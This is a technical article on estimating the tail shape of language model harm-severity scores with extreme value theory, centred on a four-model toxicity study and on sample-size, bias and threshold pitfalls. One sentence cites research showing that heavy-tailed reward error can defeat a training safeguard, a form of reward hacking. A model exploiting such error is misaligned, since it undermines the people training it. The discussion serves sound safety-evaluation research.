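# Why tail-shape estimates in language model evaluation are unstable, and how to detect false findings

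## What the shape of a tail is and why evaluators estimate it

Tail-shape estimation is a technique from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations. Hydrologists use it to estimate how far a river could rise above its recorded high. Some language model evaluators now apply it to a model's worst outputs, hoping to learn how quickly failures become rarer as they become more severe.

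An evaluator gives a model the prompts in an ordinary test set, collects the outputs and passes each one to a scorer, which may be a classifier, a second language model acting as judge, or a person. The scorer assigns each output a severity score, which is higher for worse outputs. Evaluators usually summarize these scores by their mean, which reveals little about outputs that occur once in a hundred thousand prompts. Publicly deployed models answer so many queries that such outputs still occur often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That model produces about one harmful output a day on average. People now send language models billions of queries a day.

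### Mass, magnitude and shape

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 outputs from each of three models, A, B and C, scored on a severity scale with no fixed maximum. For each model, 100 outputs score above 5, so the tail mass, the share of outputs above a fixed severity level, is 10% at level 5. Those 100 outputs have an average score of 6 for each model. This average is the tail magnitude, usually called tail value at risk (TVaR). It is written TVaR 0.9 here because it covers the worst tenth of the outputs.

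The models are indistinguishable on both statistics, but their worst hundred scores can be distributed quite differently. Model B might have most of them just above 5 and a few very far out that raise the average. Model C might have them spread fairly evenly over a short range that ends at 8. Tail shape, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), captures this difference by measuring how slowly the tail thins out as the severity level rises. The table gives the expected number of outputs per million above each level when the three tails follow the standard curves described below.

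| Severity level | Model A (ξ = 0) | Model B (ξ = 0.5) | Model C (ξ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 36,800 | 25,000 | 44,400 |
| 7 | 13,500 | 11,100 | 11,100 |
| 8 | 5,000 | 6,250 | 0 |
| 10 | 670 | 2,800 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | 830 | 0 |

Model B looks like the safest of the three at level 6 but is by far the most dangerous at level 15, where it has roughly 180 times as many outputs as model A. An evaluator who cares about moderately bad outputs would rank the models in the opposite order from one who cares about catastrophic outputs, and neither would see this disagreement from the tail mass at 5 or TVaR 0.9.

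The table also suggests why the estimate is hard. In a test set of 1,000 outputs, model B should yield about three scores above 10 and model A either one or none. Those few scores are the only direct evidence about the far tail. Evaluators have to infer the rest from the spacing of the other scores above 5 and an assumption about how that spacing continues.

### The peaks-over-threshold result

That assumption has a theorem behind it. Choose a high cut-off u, the threshold, and discard every score below it. The scores that remain are the exceedances, and n_exc stands for their number. Evaluators often state the threshold as a quantile q, so that q = 0.95 keeps the worst 5% of scores; in the example above, q is 0.9, u is 5 and n_exc is 100. Now record only the amount y by which each exceedance passes the threshold. Work from the 1970s, by Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) among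 others, established what happens to these amounts as u moves up towards the top of the distribution. Under mild conditions, and after rescaling, their distribution approaches a single family of curves whatever the original distribution looked like. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give the practical version: for a sufficiently high threshold,

P(S − u ≤ y, given S > u) ≈ G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

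where S is the severity score. When ξ = 0 the formula becomes G(y) = 1 − e^(−y/σ). This family is the generalized Pareto distribution, or GPD. It has two parameters, the shape ξ and a scale σ, which is always positive and depends on the threshold. The method of fitting it to exceedances goes by the name "peaks over threshold".

The theorem plays a role for extremes that the central limit theorem plays for averages, and it licenses the same kind of economy. An evaluator need not know the distribution of severity scores as a whole; two numbers describe its upper end. With those numbers and the tail mass at the threshold, the evaluator can calculate the probability of any score s above u, including scores that nobody has observed:

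P(S > s) ≈ P(S > u) × (1 + ξ(s − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Model B in the table has ξ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, so its probability of a score above 15 is 0.1 × (1 + 10)^(−2), or about 0.0008. This calculation works even if no observed score has reached 15. However, the theorem describes a limit that no real threshold reaches, so the GPD is an approximation, and analysts have to check how accurate it is.

The sign of ξ separates three kinds of tail:

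- **Positive ξ** gives a power-law tail. Far above the threshold, the share of outputs beyond y falls in proportion to y^(−1/ξ). With ξ = 0.5, doubling the distance from the threshold eventually cuts the share to a quarter, and goes on doing so however far out one looks.
- **Zero ξ** gives an exponential tail. Each further step of a fixed size removes the same proportion of what is left. In model A, where σ = 1, every extra point of severity divides the number of outputs by about 2.7.
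- **Negative ξ** gives a tail with an upper end, at u − σ/ξ. Model C has ξ = −0.5 and σ = 1.5, which puts the end at 5 + 3 = 8.

When ξ is positive, moments are finite only for orders below 1/ξ (Belzile, Dutang and colleagues, 2022, *A modeler's guide to extreme value software*). At ξ = 0.5 the variance is infinite. At ξ = 1 the mean is infinite too, so TVaR has no finite value for a sample average to converge to.

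ξ is easier to interpret through the expected amount by which a failure exceeds a level v, given that it has already passed v. For a GPD with ξ below 1, this amount is (σ + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ), which grows with v when ξ is positive. At v = u it reduces to σ/(1 − ξ), which equals 1 for all three models and explains why they share a TVaR of 6. The models differ at higher levels. An output from model A that has passed 15 will go 1 point further on average, the same as at 5, while one from model B will go 11 points further.

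Shape and magnitude are also algebraically separate. Doubling every score doubles both TVaR and σ but leaves ξ unchanged. Adding the same constant to every score and to the threshold also leaves ξ unchanged. Two models can therefore have identical tail shapes even if the worst tenth of one model's scores is much worse than the other's.

### Two meanings of "heavy-tailed"

The term "heavy-tailed" has two meanings, and the difference affects what a value of ξ can establish. In the narrower sense, a tail is heavy when ξ is above zero, meaning that it follows a power law. In the broader sense, a tail is heavy when it thins out more slowly than every exponential curve, meaning that for every t > 0, e^(tx) × P(S > x) grows without limit as x increases. Every power-law tail meets the broader definition, but so do some tails that don't follow a power law.

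The usual counterexample is the lognormal distribution, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal. Mikosch and Yslas (2019), in *Gumbel and Fréchet convergence of the maxima of independent random walks*, place it both among the subexponential distributions, which are heavy-tailed in the broader sense, and in what extreme value theory calls the Gumbel domain, where ξ = 0. *Characterization of valid auxiliary functions for representations of extreme value distributions* (2023) lists the normal, exponential and gamma distributions in the same domain, and none of these is heavy-tailed in either sense. So ξ = 0 covers tails of very different weight. For a standard lognormal and an exponential distribution with the same 90th percentile, about 3.6, the level exceeded once in a million draws is about 116 for the lognormal and about 22 for the exponential.

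A ξ near zero therefore does not prove that a tail is light in the broader sense. At the thresholds an evaluator can use, however, estimates of ξ for a lognormal are sometimes well above the true value of zero. *Detecting tail behavior* (2015) reports that two common estimators came out much too high on simulated data from a standard lognormal. Belzile and Davison give the mathematical reason. At a finite threshold, the best-fitting ξ is close to the slope of the reciprocal hazard there, where the hazard is the density divided by the probability remaining above that point. For the standard lognormal, this slope is about 0.28 at the 95th percentile, 0.25 at the 99th, and still 0.16 at the one-in-a-million level. An analyst who saw such estimates would probably make the opposite mistake and conclude that the tail was a power law.

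But the result depends on the lognormal's spread. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the same formula gives about 0.04 at the 95th percentile and 0.06 at the 99th. A fit at either threshold would look exponential, although the tail is heavier than any exponential.

The same ambiguity appears in the literature on language models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy-tailed error in a learned reward can defeat a standard safeguard in training, and it defines "heavy-tailed" in the broader sense. But part of its empirical check uses the Hill estimator, the average log-spacing of the largest observations, which estimates a positive ξ and so gives direct evidence only about heavy tails in the narrower sense.

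### The case for looking at tails

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) is an early argument for tail-aware evaluation of language models. It criticizes the mean win rate, a leaderboard statistic that reflects how often a model beats its rivals. The win rate doesn't measure how badly a model loses, so a model that is slightly better than its rivals on most prompts and disastrous on the rest can score well.

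Nitsure and colleagues compared twelve models on 5,000 instruction-following items, using eight automatic metrics that they merged into one score per output. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate but close to last by every other ordering they reported. Their preferred ordering uses second-order stochastic dominance, a concept from finance. Higher scores are better, so the worst outputs are in the left tail, and TVaR at a fraction p is the average score of the lowest-scoring fraction p of outputs. One model dominates another if its TVaR is at least as high at every p between 0 and 1. This condition compares means at p = 1 and worst cases at small p. Few real pairs satisfy it at every p, so the method measures how badly each pair violates it, averages the violations for each model and ranks the models by that average. It estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap (repeated resampling of the data).

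The argument against win rates is convincing, but the experiments give weaker support for focusing on the tail in particular. Flan-T5 also fell close to last under first-order dominance, which compares the two distributions quantile by quantile and gives the tail no special weight. In a second experiment, on the toxicity of five models, the first-order and second-order rankings mostly agreed. On the instruction-following task, the standard for a good ranking was a set of scores from ChatGPT, which had a rank correlation of about 0.7 to 0.75 with the second-order rankings.

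TVaR is an average of scores the evaluator already has, so computing it requires no estimate of the tail's shape, no fitted curve and no assumption about what lies beyond the data. It can still reflect differences in shape indirectly. Models A and B have the same TVaR 0.9, but when the average covers only the worst hundredth of outputs, TVaR is 8.3 for model A and 10.3 for model B. An evaluator with enough data could report that average without estimating ξ.

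ξ also summarizes the tail without depending on one chosen depth and, more importantly, lets evaluators extrapolate past the worst output in the test set, which no average of observed scores can do. This is useful to anyone who must judge a deployment of millions of queries from a test of a few thousand. Angell and colleagues already use extreme value theory for a related purpose, to predict the worst-case risk on queries outside their evaluation set. Whether ξ is useful in an ordinary comparison of models is an empirical question. If models that matched in mean and TVaR always matched in tail shape too, ξ would only add a new source of error to the comparison.

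### A test on four models

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, June 2026) tested that question on four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each model completed the same 30,000 prompts once. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings used to provoke toxic continuations. Zhou scored each completion, without its prompt, using Detoxify, an open-source classifier that returns a probability between 0 and 1 that a text is toxic. The planned threshold of q = 0.95 leaves about 1,500 exceedances per model. Zhou hypothesized that at least one pair of models would be practically equivalent in mean severity and in TVaR 0.9 but differ in ξ by more than 0.10. Zhou fixed that margin, the tolerances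 for "practically equivalent" and a five-gate protocol for accepting a difference before the 30,000-prompt runs, and no pair passed.

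## How sample size limits a shape estimate

A tail fit uses only the exceedances, which are the scores above a chosen threshold. At Zhou's planned threshold of q = 0.95, each model's 30,000 scores yield 1,500 exceedances, and the other 28,500 scores only help locate the threshold. Estimating mean severity on the same test set would use all 30,000 scores. At q = 0.99, only 300 exceedances remain.

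A larger test set also helps less than proportionally, because the fit should use a smaller share of its scores. The GPD is a limit for high thresholds, so the threshold should rise as data accumulate. Belzile and Davison, in their 2026 review, advise against keeping a fixed share of the scores at every sample size. They put the minimum for any fit at about 20 exceedances, which takes 400 prompts at q = 0.95.

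### The standard error of ξ

Evaluators usually fit the GPD by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ξ and σ that make the observed exceedances most probable. In large samples the standard error of the resulting estimate is

SE ≈ (1 + ξ)/√n_exc.

With 100 exceedances from an exponential tail (ξ = 0), the standard error of the shape estimate is 0.10, so a 95% interval extends about 0.20 on either side of the estimate. With the same number of exceedances, the standard error is 0.15 at ξ = 0.5 and 0.20 at ξ = 1. Halving the standard error requires four times as many exceedances.

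The formula comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the parameters move away from their best values. *Efficient likelihood-based inference for the generalized Pareto distribution* (Nagatsuka and Balakrishnan, 2021) gives the full matrix. If the evaluator knew σ, the variance of the shape estimate would be (1 + ξ)(1 + 2ξ)/(2n_exc), which is half the variance when σ is unknown if ξ = 0. But σ must be estimated from the same exceedances, and the errors in the two parameters have a correlation of −1/√(2(1 + ξ)), or about −0.71 at ξ = 0. A heavier tail with a smaller scale fits a small sample almost as well as a lighter tail with a larger scale.

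The formula holds only for ξ above −1/2. Below that value, the tail ends so abruptly that the position of its upper endpoint dominates the likelihood, and the usual large-sample theory fails. Below −1, no maximum likelihood estimate exists. Such values are rare in hydrology but do occur with severity scores that have a maximum.

Simulations support the formula at moderate sample sizes. *Estimation of the shape parameter of a generalized Pareto distribution* (2012) drew 1,000 samples from a Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom, for which ξ = 1, and fitted the GPD to the largest 100 observations in each. The mean squared error was 0.0384, which gives a root mean squared error of 0.196, compared with 0.20 from the formula.

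The Hill estimator has a smaller standard error, ξ/√n_exc, and in the same simulation its mean squared error was a quarter of that of maximum likelihood. But it assumes that ξ is positive, which is often the point in dispute. It also takes logarithms of the scores, so the scores must be positive, and adding a constant to all of them changes the estimate. Estimators that allow either sign of ξ gain much less. *Bias-Corrected Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Parameters of the Generalized Pareto Distribution* (Giles, Feng and Godwin, 2011) compared several of them on simulated data. With 100 exceedances and ξ = 0.4, the best had a mean squared error about 14% below that of maximum likelihood, an improvement that an evaluator could match by collecting about 16 more exceedances.

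### The smallest difference two models can show

Comparing two models is harder than describing one, because both estimates are uncertain. Suppose each model has n_exc exceedances and a shape near ξ, and treat the outputs as independent (repeated samples from one prompt are not). The two variances add, so the estimated gap has a standard error of (1 + ξ)√(2/n_exc). A two-sided test with false-positive rate α declares a difference when the gap exceeds z_α/2 standard errors, where z_α/2 is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2. To pass this cut-off with probability 1 − β, which is the power of the test, the true gap Δξ has to be at least z_α/2 + z_β standard errors. Solving for the sample size gives

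n_exc ≥ 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²(1 + ξ)²/(Δξ)².

For α = 0.05 and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and at ξ = 0 the bound is about 15.7/(Δξ)². Zhou derives this bound and tabulates it for ξ = 0. The last two columns below apply the same formula at ξ = 0.9, close to the value from Zhou's first fits, where the bound is 1.9², or about 3.6, times as large.

| True gap Δξ | Exceedances per model, ξ = 0 | Prompts at q = 0.95 | Exceedances per model, ξ = 0.9 | Prompts at q = 0.95 |
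|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 22,700 | 453,000 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 | 11,600 | 231,000 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 5,670 | 113,000 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 1,420 | 28,400 |

Zhou chose the 30,000-prompt design from the row for 0.10. It gives 1,500 exceedances instead of the required 1,570, which reduces the power only from 80% to about 78%. Testing several pairs requires more prompts. Four models make six pairs, so Zhou planned to divide α by six. At that stricter level, the same formula requires about 2,420 exceedances per model for a gap of 0.10, or 48,400 prompts. The bound is for an ordinary two-sample test, and Zhou's full protocol is stricter.

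Most test sets are far smaller than this. The next table gives the smallest gap detectable with 80% power at each test set size, again at q = 0.95 and α = 0.05.

| Prompts per model | Exceedances | 95% interval for one model, ξ = 0 | Smallest detectable gap, ξ = 0 | Smallest detectable gap, ξ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | ± 0.62 | 1.25 | 2.38 |
| 500 | 25 | ± 0.39 | 0.79 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 50 | ± 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.06 |
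| 2,000 | 100 | ± 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 500 | ± 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 30,000 | 1,500 | ± 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The first row is hypothetical, since ten exceedances are too few for any fit, and the large-sample formula probably understates the error in the second row too. Even so, a gap of 0.79 is larger than the difference in shape between an exponential tail and a power law with infinite variance.

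Models A and B from the opening example are far apart at level 15. Their values of ξ differ by 0.5, and each model had 100 exceedances. The estimated difference in ξ would have a standard error of √((1² + 1.5²)/100), or 0.18, which gives a power of about 79%. A test with samples of that size would therefore miss even this difference about one time in five.

Many benchmarks have fewer than 1,000 items. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists several that developers use to test advanced models, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, FrontierMath, with about 300 items, and MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions. None of these measures the severity of harm, but severity tests of the same sizes would have 25, about 15 and about four exceedances at q = 0.95. The paper adds that items from different sub-tasks do not come from one distribution,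 so evaluators should analyse each sub-task separately. A severity test with 55 examples per task, the average in LiveBench, would then yield about three exceedances per fit.

### The 2,000-prompt pilot

Before the main comparison, Zhou ran a pilot on a single model, Qwen2.5-3B. Zhou added random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt's words inside the model, to see whether this changed the tail of the toxicity scores. Zhou tested four noise levels, expressed as fractions of the vectors' typical size, with 2,000 prompts at each. At q = 0.95, this left 100 exceedances per noise level.

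| Noise level | Estimated ξ | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.686 | 0.235 to 1.004 |
| 0.05 | 0.749 | 0.419 to 1.068 |
| 0.25 | 0.971 | 0.652 to 1.325 |
| 0.50 | 0.899 | 0.506 to 1.238 |

The estimate rises from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 at a noise level of 0.25. This increase of 0.28 is nearly three times Zhou's margin of 0.10. A researcher could easily report it as a finding that noisy inputs make a model's worst outputs more extreme.

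The observed gap is too small to support this reading. With ξ around 0.83 and 100 exceedances in each condition, the gap has a standard error of 1.83 × √(2/100), or 0.26, so the observed gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. The true gap would have to be about 0.72 for a test to have 80% power at this sample size.

Even 1.1 standard errors overstates the evidence, because the two conditions compared gave the lowest and highest of four estimates. If noise had no effect, each estimate would still vary with a standard deviation of about 0.18. The range of four independent normal values averages 2.06 standard deviations, which here is 0.38. Zhou's four estimates have a range of 0.28, and four identical conditions would show a range at least that large in roughly 69% of repetitions. The estimates also do not rise steadily with the noise, since the highest noise level gave a lower ξ than the second-highest.

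Zhou then repeated the two conditions with 30,000 prompts each. The estimates were 0.907 without noise and 0.916 with it, a gap of 0.009. Most of the change came from the condition without noise, where the pilot estimate was 0.22 too low, or about 1.2 standard errors. The new gap has a standard error of 0.07 and a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.15, which rules out an effect of 0.28 but not one of 0.10. These figures also depend on the GPD being the right model, and the values near 0.9 turned out to be partly a product of the scoring scale.

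### Why the fit looked good

Zhou had checked the fit in the pilot with the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the observed distribution of the exceedances with the fitted curve and gives extra weight to the two ends. A p-value below 0.05 would have led to rejection, but the p-values for the four conditions were 0.61, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.86.

A pass means that some GPD describes the exceedances about as well as chance allows, but the data may not be enough to determine which one. If two GPDs have the same median and shapes of 0.69 and 0.97, the pilot's lowest and highest estimates, the shares of exceedances expected beyond any given point differ by at most about 3.3 percentage points. For example, beyond the point where we expect 10 exceedances in 100 under the first curve, we expect 13 under the second. Random variation in such a count is about three, so a sample of 100 that fits one curve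 will usually fit the other. The relative difference is larger further out. Beyond the point where we expect one exceedance in 1,000 under the first curve, we expect between four and five under the second, but a sample of 100 has almost no observations there.

The test is also weak at detecting exceedances that do not follow a GPD. The share of a sample that falls below the true median has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n_exc, which is 5 percentage points for 100 exceedances and 1.3 for 1,500. A fitted curve that misplaces 3% of the exceedances would go unnoticed in the smaller sample but be more than two standard deviations out in the larger one. Fitting makes detection harder because ξ and σ adjust to the same data and absorb part of the misfit. At 30,000 prompts, the test rejected the GPD for three of Zhou's four models, with p-values of 0.020 or less. Qwen, the model in the pilot, passed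 again, but with a p-value of only 0.080.

A goodness-of-fit test is thus more likely to pass when there are few exceedances, even though the shape estimate is then less reliable. Zhou's protocol therefore requires at least 500 exceedances, whatever the test result. The pilot would not have met that minimum, but even 500 exceedances are too few to reliably detect a gap of 0.10.

### Bias in small samples

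Small samples also bias the estimate of ξ downwards. Using 50,000 simulated samples for each setting, Giles and colleagues measured the average error when the data follow a GPD. At ξ = 0.4, the estimate was too low by 11.8% with 50 exceedances, 5.9% with 100, 3.0% with 200 and 1.1% with 500. The bias is about 0.047 at 50 exceedances and roughly halves each time the sample doubles. The large-sample standard error is also slightly too small. At 50 exceedances it is 0.198, while the typical error in the simulation, including bias, was 0.22. The two agree closely by 500 exceedances.

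Smaller samples give less accurate shape estimates. In *Improved inference for the generalized Pareto distribution*, Pires, Cysneiros and Cribari-Neto (2018) report that with 25 exceedances, the number a 500-prompt test set provides, the estimate was too low by 19% at ξ = 0.5 and 9% at ξ = 1. The error in ξ was roughly 0.09 in both cases.

The estimates are also skewed. In *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, Belzile and Davison (2020) simulated samples of 20 to 50 exceedances and found a long lower tail in the estimates of ξ. As the sample grew, the median and lower quartile rose, while the upper quartile barely changed. The estimate of σ is biased upwards, which partly offsets the bias in ξ, but predictions far into the tail still tend to understate how large extreme events will be, which in a safety evaluation makes rare failures look milder than they are.

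The bias matters little in a single comparison. In the *t*-distribution simulation with 100 exceedances and ξ = 1, the average estimate was about 0.03 too low, so bias can explain little of the 0.22 shortfall in Zhou's pilot. When two models have equal numbers of exceedances and similar shapes, most of the bias cancels. It matters more when an evaluator applies one fixed severity level to both models, because the better-behaved model then has fewer exceedances and will tend to look lighter-tailed for that reason alone. Averaging estimates of ξ over many small test sets reduces the random errors but not the bias.

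Giles and colleagues derived a formula for the bias and subtracted the result from the estimate. At ξ = 0.4 and 50 exceedances, this reduced the bias from 11.8% to 1.0% and the typical error from 0.22 to 0.19. An error of 0.19 is still too large for most comparisons between models. The formula breaks down as ξ approaches −1/3, so they applied it only to estimates of −0.2 or above.

### Intervals that miss too often

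A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The share of samples in which it does is called its coverage, and for tail quantities coverage is often below 95%.

Symmetric intervals can hide much of the upward risk in a tail estimate. Belzile and Davison studied daily rainfall at Maiquetía in Venezuela, where nearly four decades of records gave them 142 exceedances. They estimated a typical value for the heaviest daily rainfall in 50 years at 148 mm, with a 95% interval from 109 to 247 mm. The interval extends 39 mm below the estimate and 99 mm above it, a difference that the estimate plus or minus two standard errors would have missed. They used the profile likelihood, which refits the other parameters for each candidate value and keeps the values that remain reasonably compatible with the data. In their simulations this method was adequate overall,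 though less so for predictions very far into the tail.

Tests of ξ show a moderate version of the problem. With 25 exceedances and ξ = 0.5, Pires and colleagues found that a likelihood test rejected the true value of ξ in 7.0% of cases, compared with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. Setting the cut-off with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates samples from a GPD with the hypothesized shape, lowered the rate to 4.6%.

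The ordinary bootstrap is more fragile. No resample can contain a score worse than the worst one observed, and about 37% of resamples omit that score. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) reports that nominal 95% bootstrap intervals for the probability of a rare event covered the true value far less often than stated in a heavy-tailed case with fewer than ten million samples. When a variant fitted a GPD to each resample, the bias of the fitted model began to show as the sample grew and the intervals narrowed. Nagatsuka and Balakrishnan tested the bootstrap-t, which rescales each resampled estimate by its standard error, on ξ itself. Combined with maximum likelihood, it worked poorly for negative ξ at sample sizes of 20 and 100. Zhou's intervals come from the simpler percentile bootstrap, so this result does not directly apply to them, but it is a reason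 to check their coverage by simulation before relying on whether two intervals overlap.

A large sample does not prevent every failure. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) tested confidence intervals for TVaR, which finance calls conditional value at risk, at the 0.998 level. Coverage was close to 95% for most of the distributions tested, but for one Burr distribution, a type of power law, it was only 73% even with 50,000 observations. That distribution approaches the GPD slowly, so the selection procedure chose a high threshold, on average the 96th percentile, which left about 2,000 exceedances.

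Small samples also cause problems for means, though milder ones. The standard interval for a benchmark average relies on the central limit theorem, and Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated right-or-wrong scores. They drew 100 true accuracies at random and generated 200 test sets for each at several sizes. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also had coverage below 95%, and coverage for both methods was worse on smaller test sets. If a model answers every question correctly, the standard interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains.

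For accuracy, however, a different interval formula is enough. Bowyer and colleagues found that the Wilson interval, designed for proportions, and a simple Bayesian interval both came close to the stated coverage even in small samples. Accuracy can also be estimated far more precisely than tail shape. With 2,000 prompts per model, an evaluator has 80% power to detect an accuracy difference of about 4.4 percentage points between two models that are each right about half the time. With the same prompts, the evaluator can detect a difference in ξ only if it is 0.40 or more. A more accurate interval for ξ would show that uncertainty correctly but not reduce it. Lowering the threshold would give more exceedances from the same prompts, but could include ordinary scores that do not follow the tail.

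## How the choice of threshold changes the result

A lower threshold gives a less noisy estimate of ξ from the same prompts, but it also includes ordinary scores in the fit, which bias the estimate towards the shape of their own distribution. Running more prompts at the same quantile doesn't reduce this bias.

Normally distributed scores show how large the bias can be. Their limiting ξ is zero, but at every finite level a normal tail thins out faster than an exponential one, and a GPD can match this only with a negative ξ. Belzile and Davison fitted the GPD to ten million simulated exceedances at each of three thresholds, so sampling error is negligible. The table combines their fitted values with standard errors from the formula (1 + ξ)/√n_exc. "Total error" is the root mean squared distance of the estimate from the limiting value of zero.

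| Threshold | Fitted ξ | Standard error, 2,000 prompts | Total error, 2,000 prompts | Standard error, 30,000 prompts | Total error, 30,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.90 | −0.123 | 0.062 | 0.14 | 0.016 | 0.12 |
| q = 0.95 | −0.117 | 0.088 | 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.12 |
| q = 0.99 | −0.088 | 0.204 | 0.22 | 0.053 | 0.10 |

With 2,000 prompts, the lowest threshold gives the smallest total error, because sampling error dominates at higher thresholds. With 30,000 prompts, the highest threshold is best, because bias dominates.

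A large test set also makes the bias look like a real finding. With 30,000 prompts at q = 0.95, a typical 95% interval for ξ would run from about −0.16 to −0.07 and exclude zero. The evaluator would conclude that the scores have an upper end, which the fitted curve would place about 5.6 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution has no upper end, although a draw exceeds that level only about once in 100 million times. Raising the threshold reduces the bias very slowly. The slope of the reciprocal hazard, which approximates the fitted ξ, is still −0.04 at the level that a normal variable exceeds once in a million draws.

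But a fitted ξ can predict extremes better than the limiting value. For the standard lognormal, whose limiting ξ is also zero, Belzile and Davison obtained a fitted value of 0.25 at the 95th percentile. With that value, the GPD predicted the level exceeded once in 1,000 draws almost exactly. With ξ set to zero, the prediction was 68% of the true level. An estimate of ξ therefore describes the tail over a particular range, so readers need to know the threshold to interpret it.

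### Threshold stability

If a GPD describes the exceedances above a threshold u exactly, it also describes those above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ. To see why, take the probability that a score exceeds v by more than y, given that it has passed v:

P(S − v > y, given S > v) = P(S > v + y)/P(S > v)

= [(1 + ξ(v − u + y)/σ_u)/(1 + ξ(v − u)/σ_u)]^(−1/ξ)

= (1 + ξy/σ_v)^(−1/ξ), where σ_v = σ_u + ξ(v − u).

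The last line is again a GPD in which only the scale has changed, by a known amount. For model B from the opening example, with ξ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5 at level 5, moving the threshold to 7 raises σ to 1.5 and leaves ξ at 0.5.

A parameter stability plot uses this property as a check. The analyst fits the GPD at a series of thresholds and plots each estimate of ξ, with its confidence interval, against the threshold. If the GPD holds from some threshold upwards, the estimates from there on should differ only by sampling error, and σ_v − ξv should level off too. The usual advice is to take the lowest threshold above which the plot is flat, because it keeps the most data. If the estimates keep drifting in one direction, as they would for a very large normal sample, no single ξ describes the tail.

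The plot is easy to misread because neighbouring estimates share most of their data. With 30,000 prompts, the 900 exceedances at q = 0.97 are all among the 1,500 at q = 0.95. When the GPD holds, the correlation between two such estimates is the square root of the ratio of their sample sizes, which is √(900/1,500) = 0.77 here. Between q = 0.96 and q = 0.97 it is 0.87. A few unusual scores near the top enter every fit and shift the whole curve in the same direction, so estimates that agree along a smooth stretch of the plot are much weaker evidence than the same number of agreeing estimates from separate test sets.

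The overlap also reduces how far two estimates should differ by chance. For ξ near zero, the difference between the estimates at q = 0.95 and q = 0.97 has a standard error of √(1/900 − 1/1,500), or 0.021. An analyst who treated the estimates as independent would get 0.042 and accept twice as much drift as chance can explain.

At high thresholds the intervals are so wide that almost any value of ξ is compatible with the data. A plot can therefore appear stable merely because it is uninformative. Belzile and Davison also point out that stability doesn't establish that the GPD fits. They recommend checking the fit separately, with attention to the largest observations.

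### Mean-excess plots

A mean-excess plot requires no fitted curve. For each threshold v, the analyst takes the scores above v, averages the amounts by which they exceed it, and plots this average against v. Under a GPD with ξ below 1, the expected average is (σ_u + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ), the expression used earlier to compare models A and B. It is linear in v, with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The line is horizontal for model A, where ξ = 0. For model B, where ξ = 0.5, it rises by one point for every point of severity. For model C, where ξ = −0.5, it falls by a third of a point for every point of severity until it reaches zero at level 8. The analyst looks for the level above which the plot becomes straight and reads the sign of ξ from the slope.

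Real plots are less clear. For standard normal data, the expected mean excess falls from 0.47 at the 90th percentile to 0.42 at the 95th and 0.34 at the 99th. The slope between these points changes only from −0.15 to −0.12, so over this range the curve could be mistaken for the straight line of a tail with an upper end. The right-hand side of the plot matters most but is also the noisiest, because each point there averages only a few scores. If ξ is 0.5 or more, one extreme score can change the slope of that whole side, and if ξ is 1 or more, the mean excess is infinite and can't be estimated. Neighbouring points share data here too.

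Belzile and Davison applied both plots to 3,311 daily rainfall totals above 2 mm, recorded in Padua in the summers from 1878 to 2016. They considered thresholds from 13.6 mm, with 663 exceedances, to 65.5 mm, with 17. The mean-excess plot seemed to stabilize only near 50 mm, which leaves about 40 exceedances. An automatic version of this method, which fits a weighted line to the plot, selected the lowest threshold, although its line ran below every plotted point above 40 mm. On the stability plot, the estimates of ξ rose until about 40 mm, but their intervals were so wide that the lowest threshold was still acceptable. The two plots therefore gave defensible thresholds for the same data that differed by a factor of about 16 in the number of exceedances.

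### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator depends on the threshold even more strongly. For scores S_i above a threshold u, its formula is

H = (1/n_exc) × Σ log(S_i/u).

If the tail above the threshold u is an exact power law, with P(S > s | S > u) = (s/u)^(−1/ξ), then log(S/u) for values above u follows an exponential distribution with mean ξ. The maximum likelihood estimate of ξ is the average of log(S/u) over the n_exc values above u, and its variance is ξ²/n_exc.

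Most power-law tails are exact only in the limit. At a finite threshold, H has a bias of about A/(1 − ρ), where A is the gap between the tail's local shape at the threshold and its limiting ξ. The number ρ, which is zero or negative, describes how quickly this gap closes as the threshold rises. The mean squared error is roughly

ξ²/n_exc + A²/(1 − ρ)².

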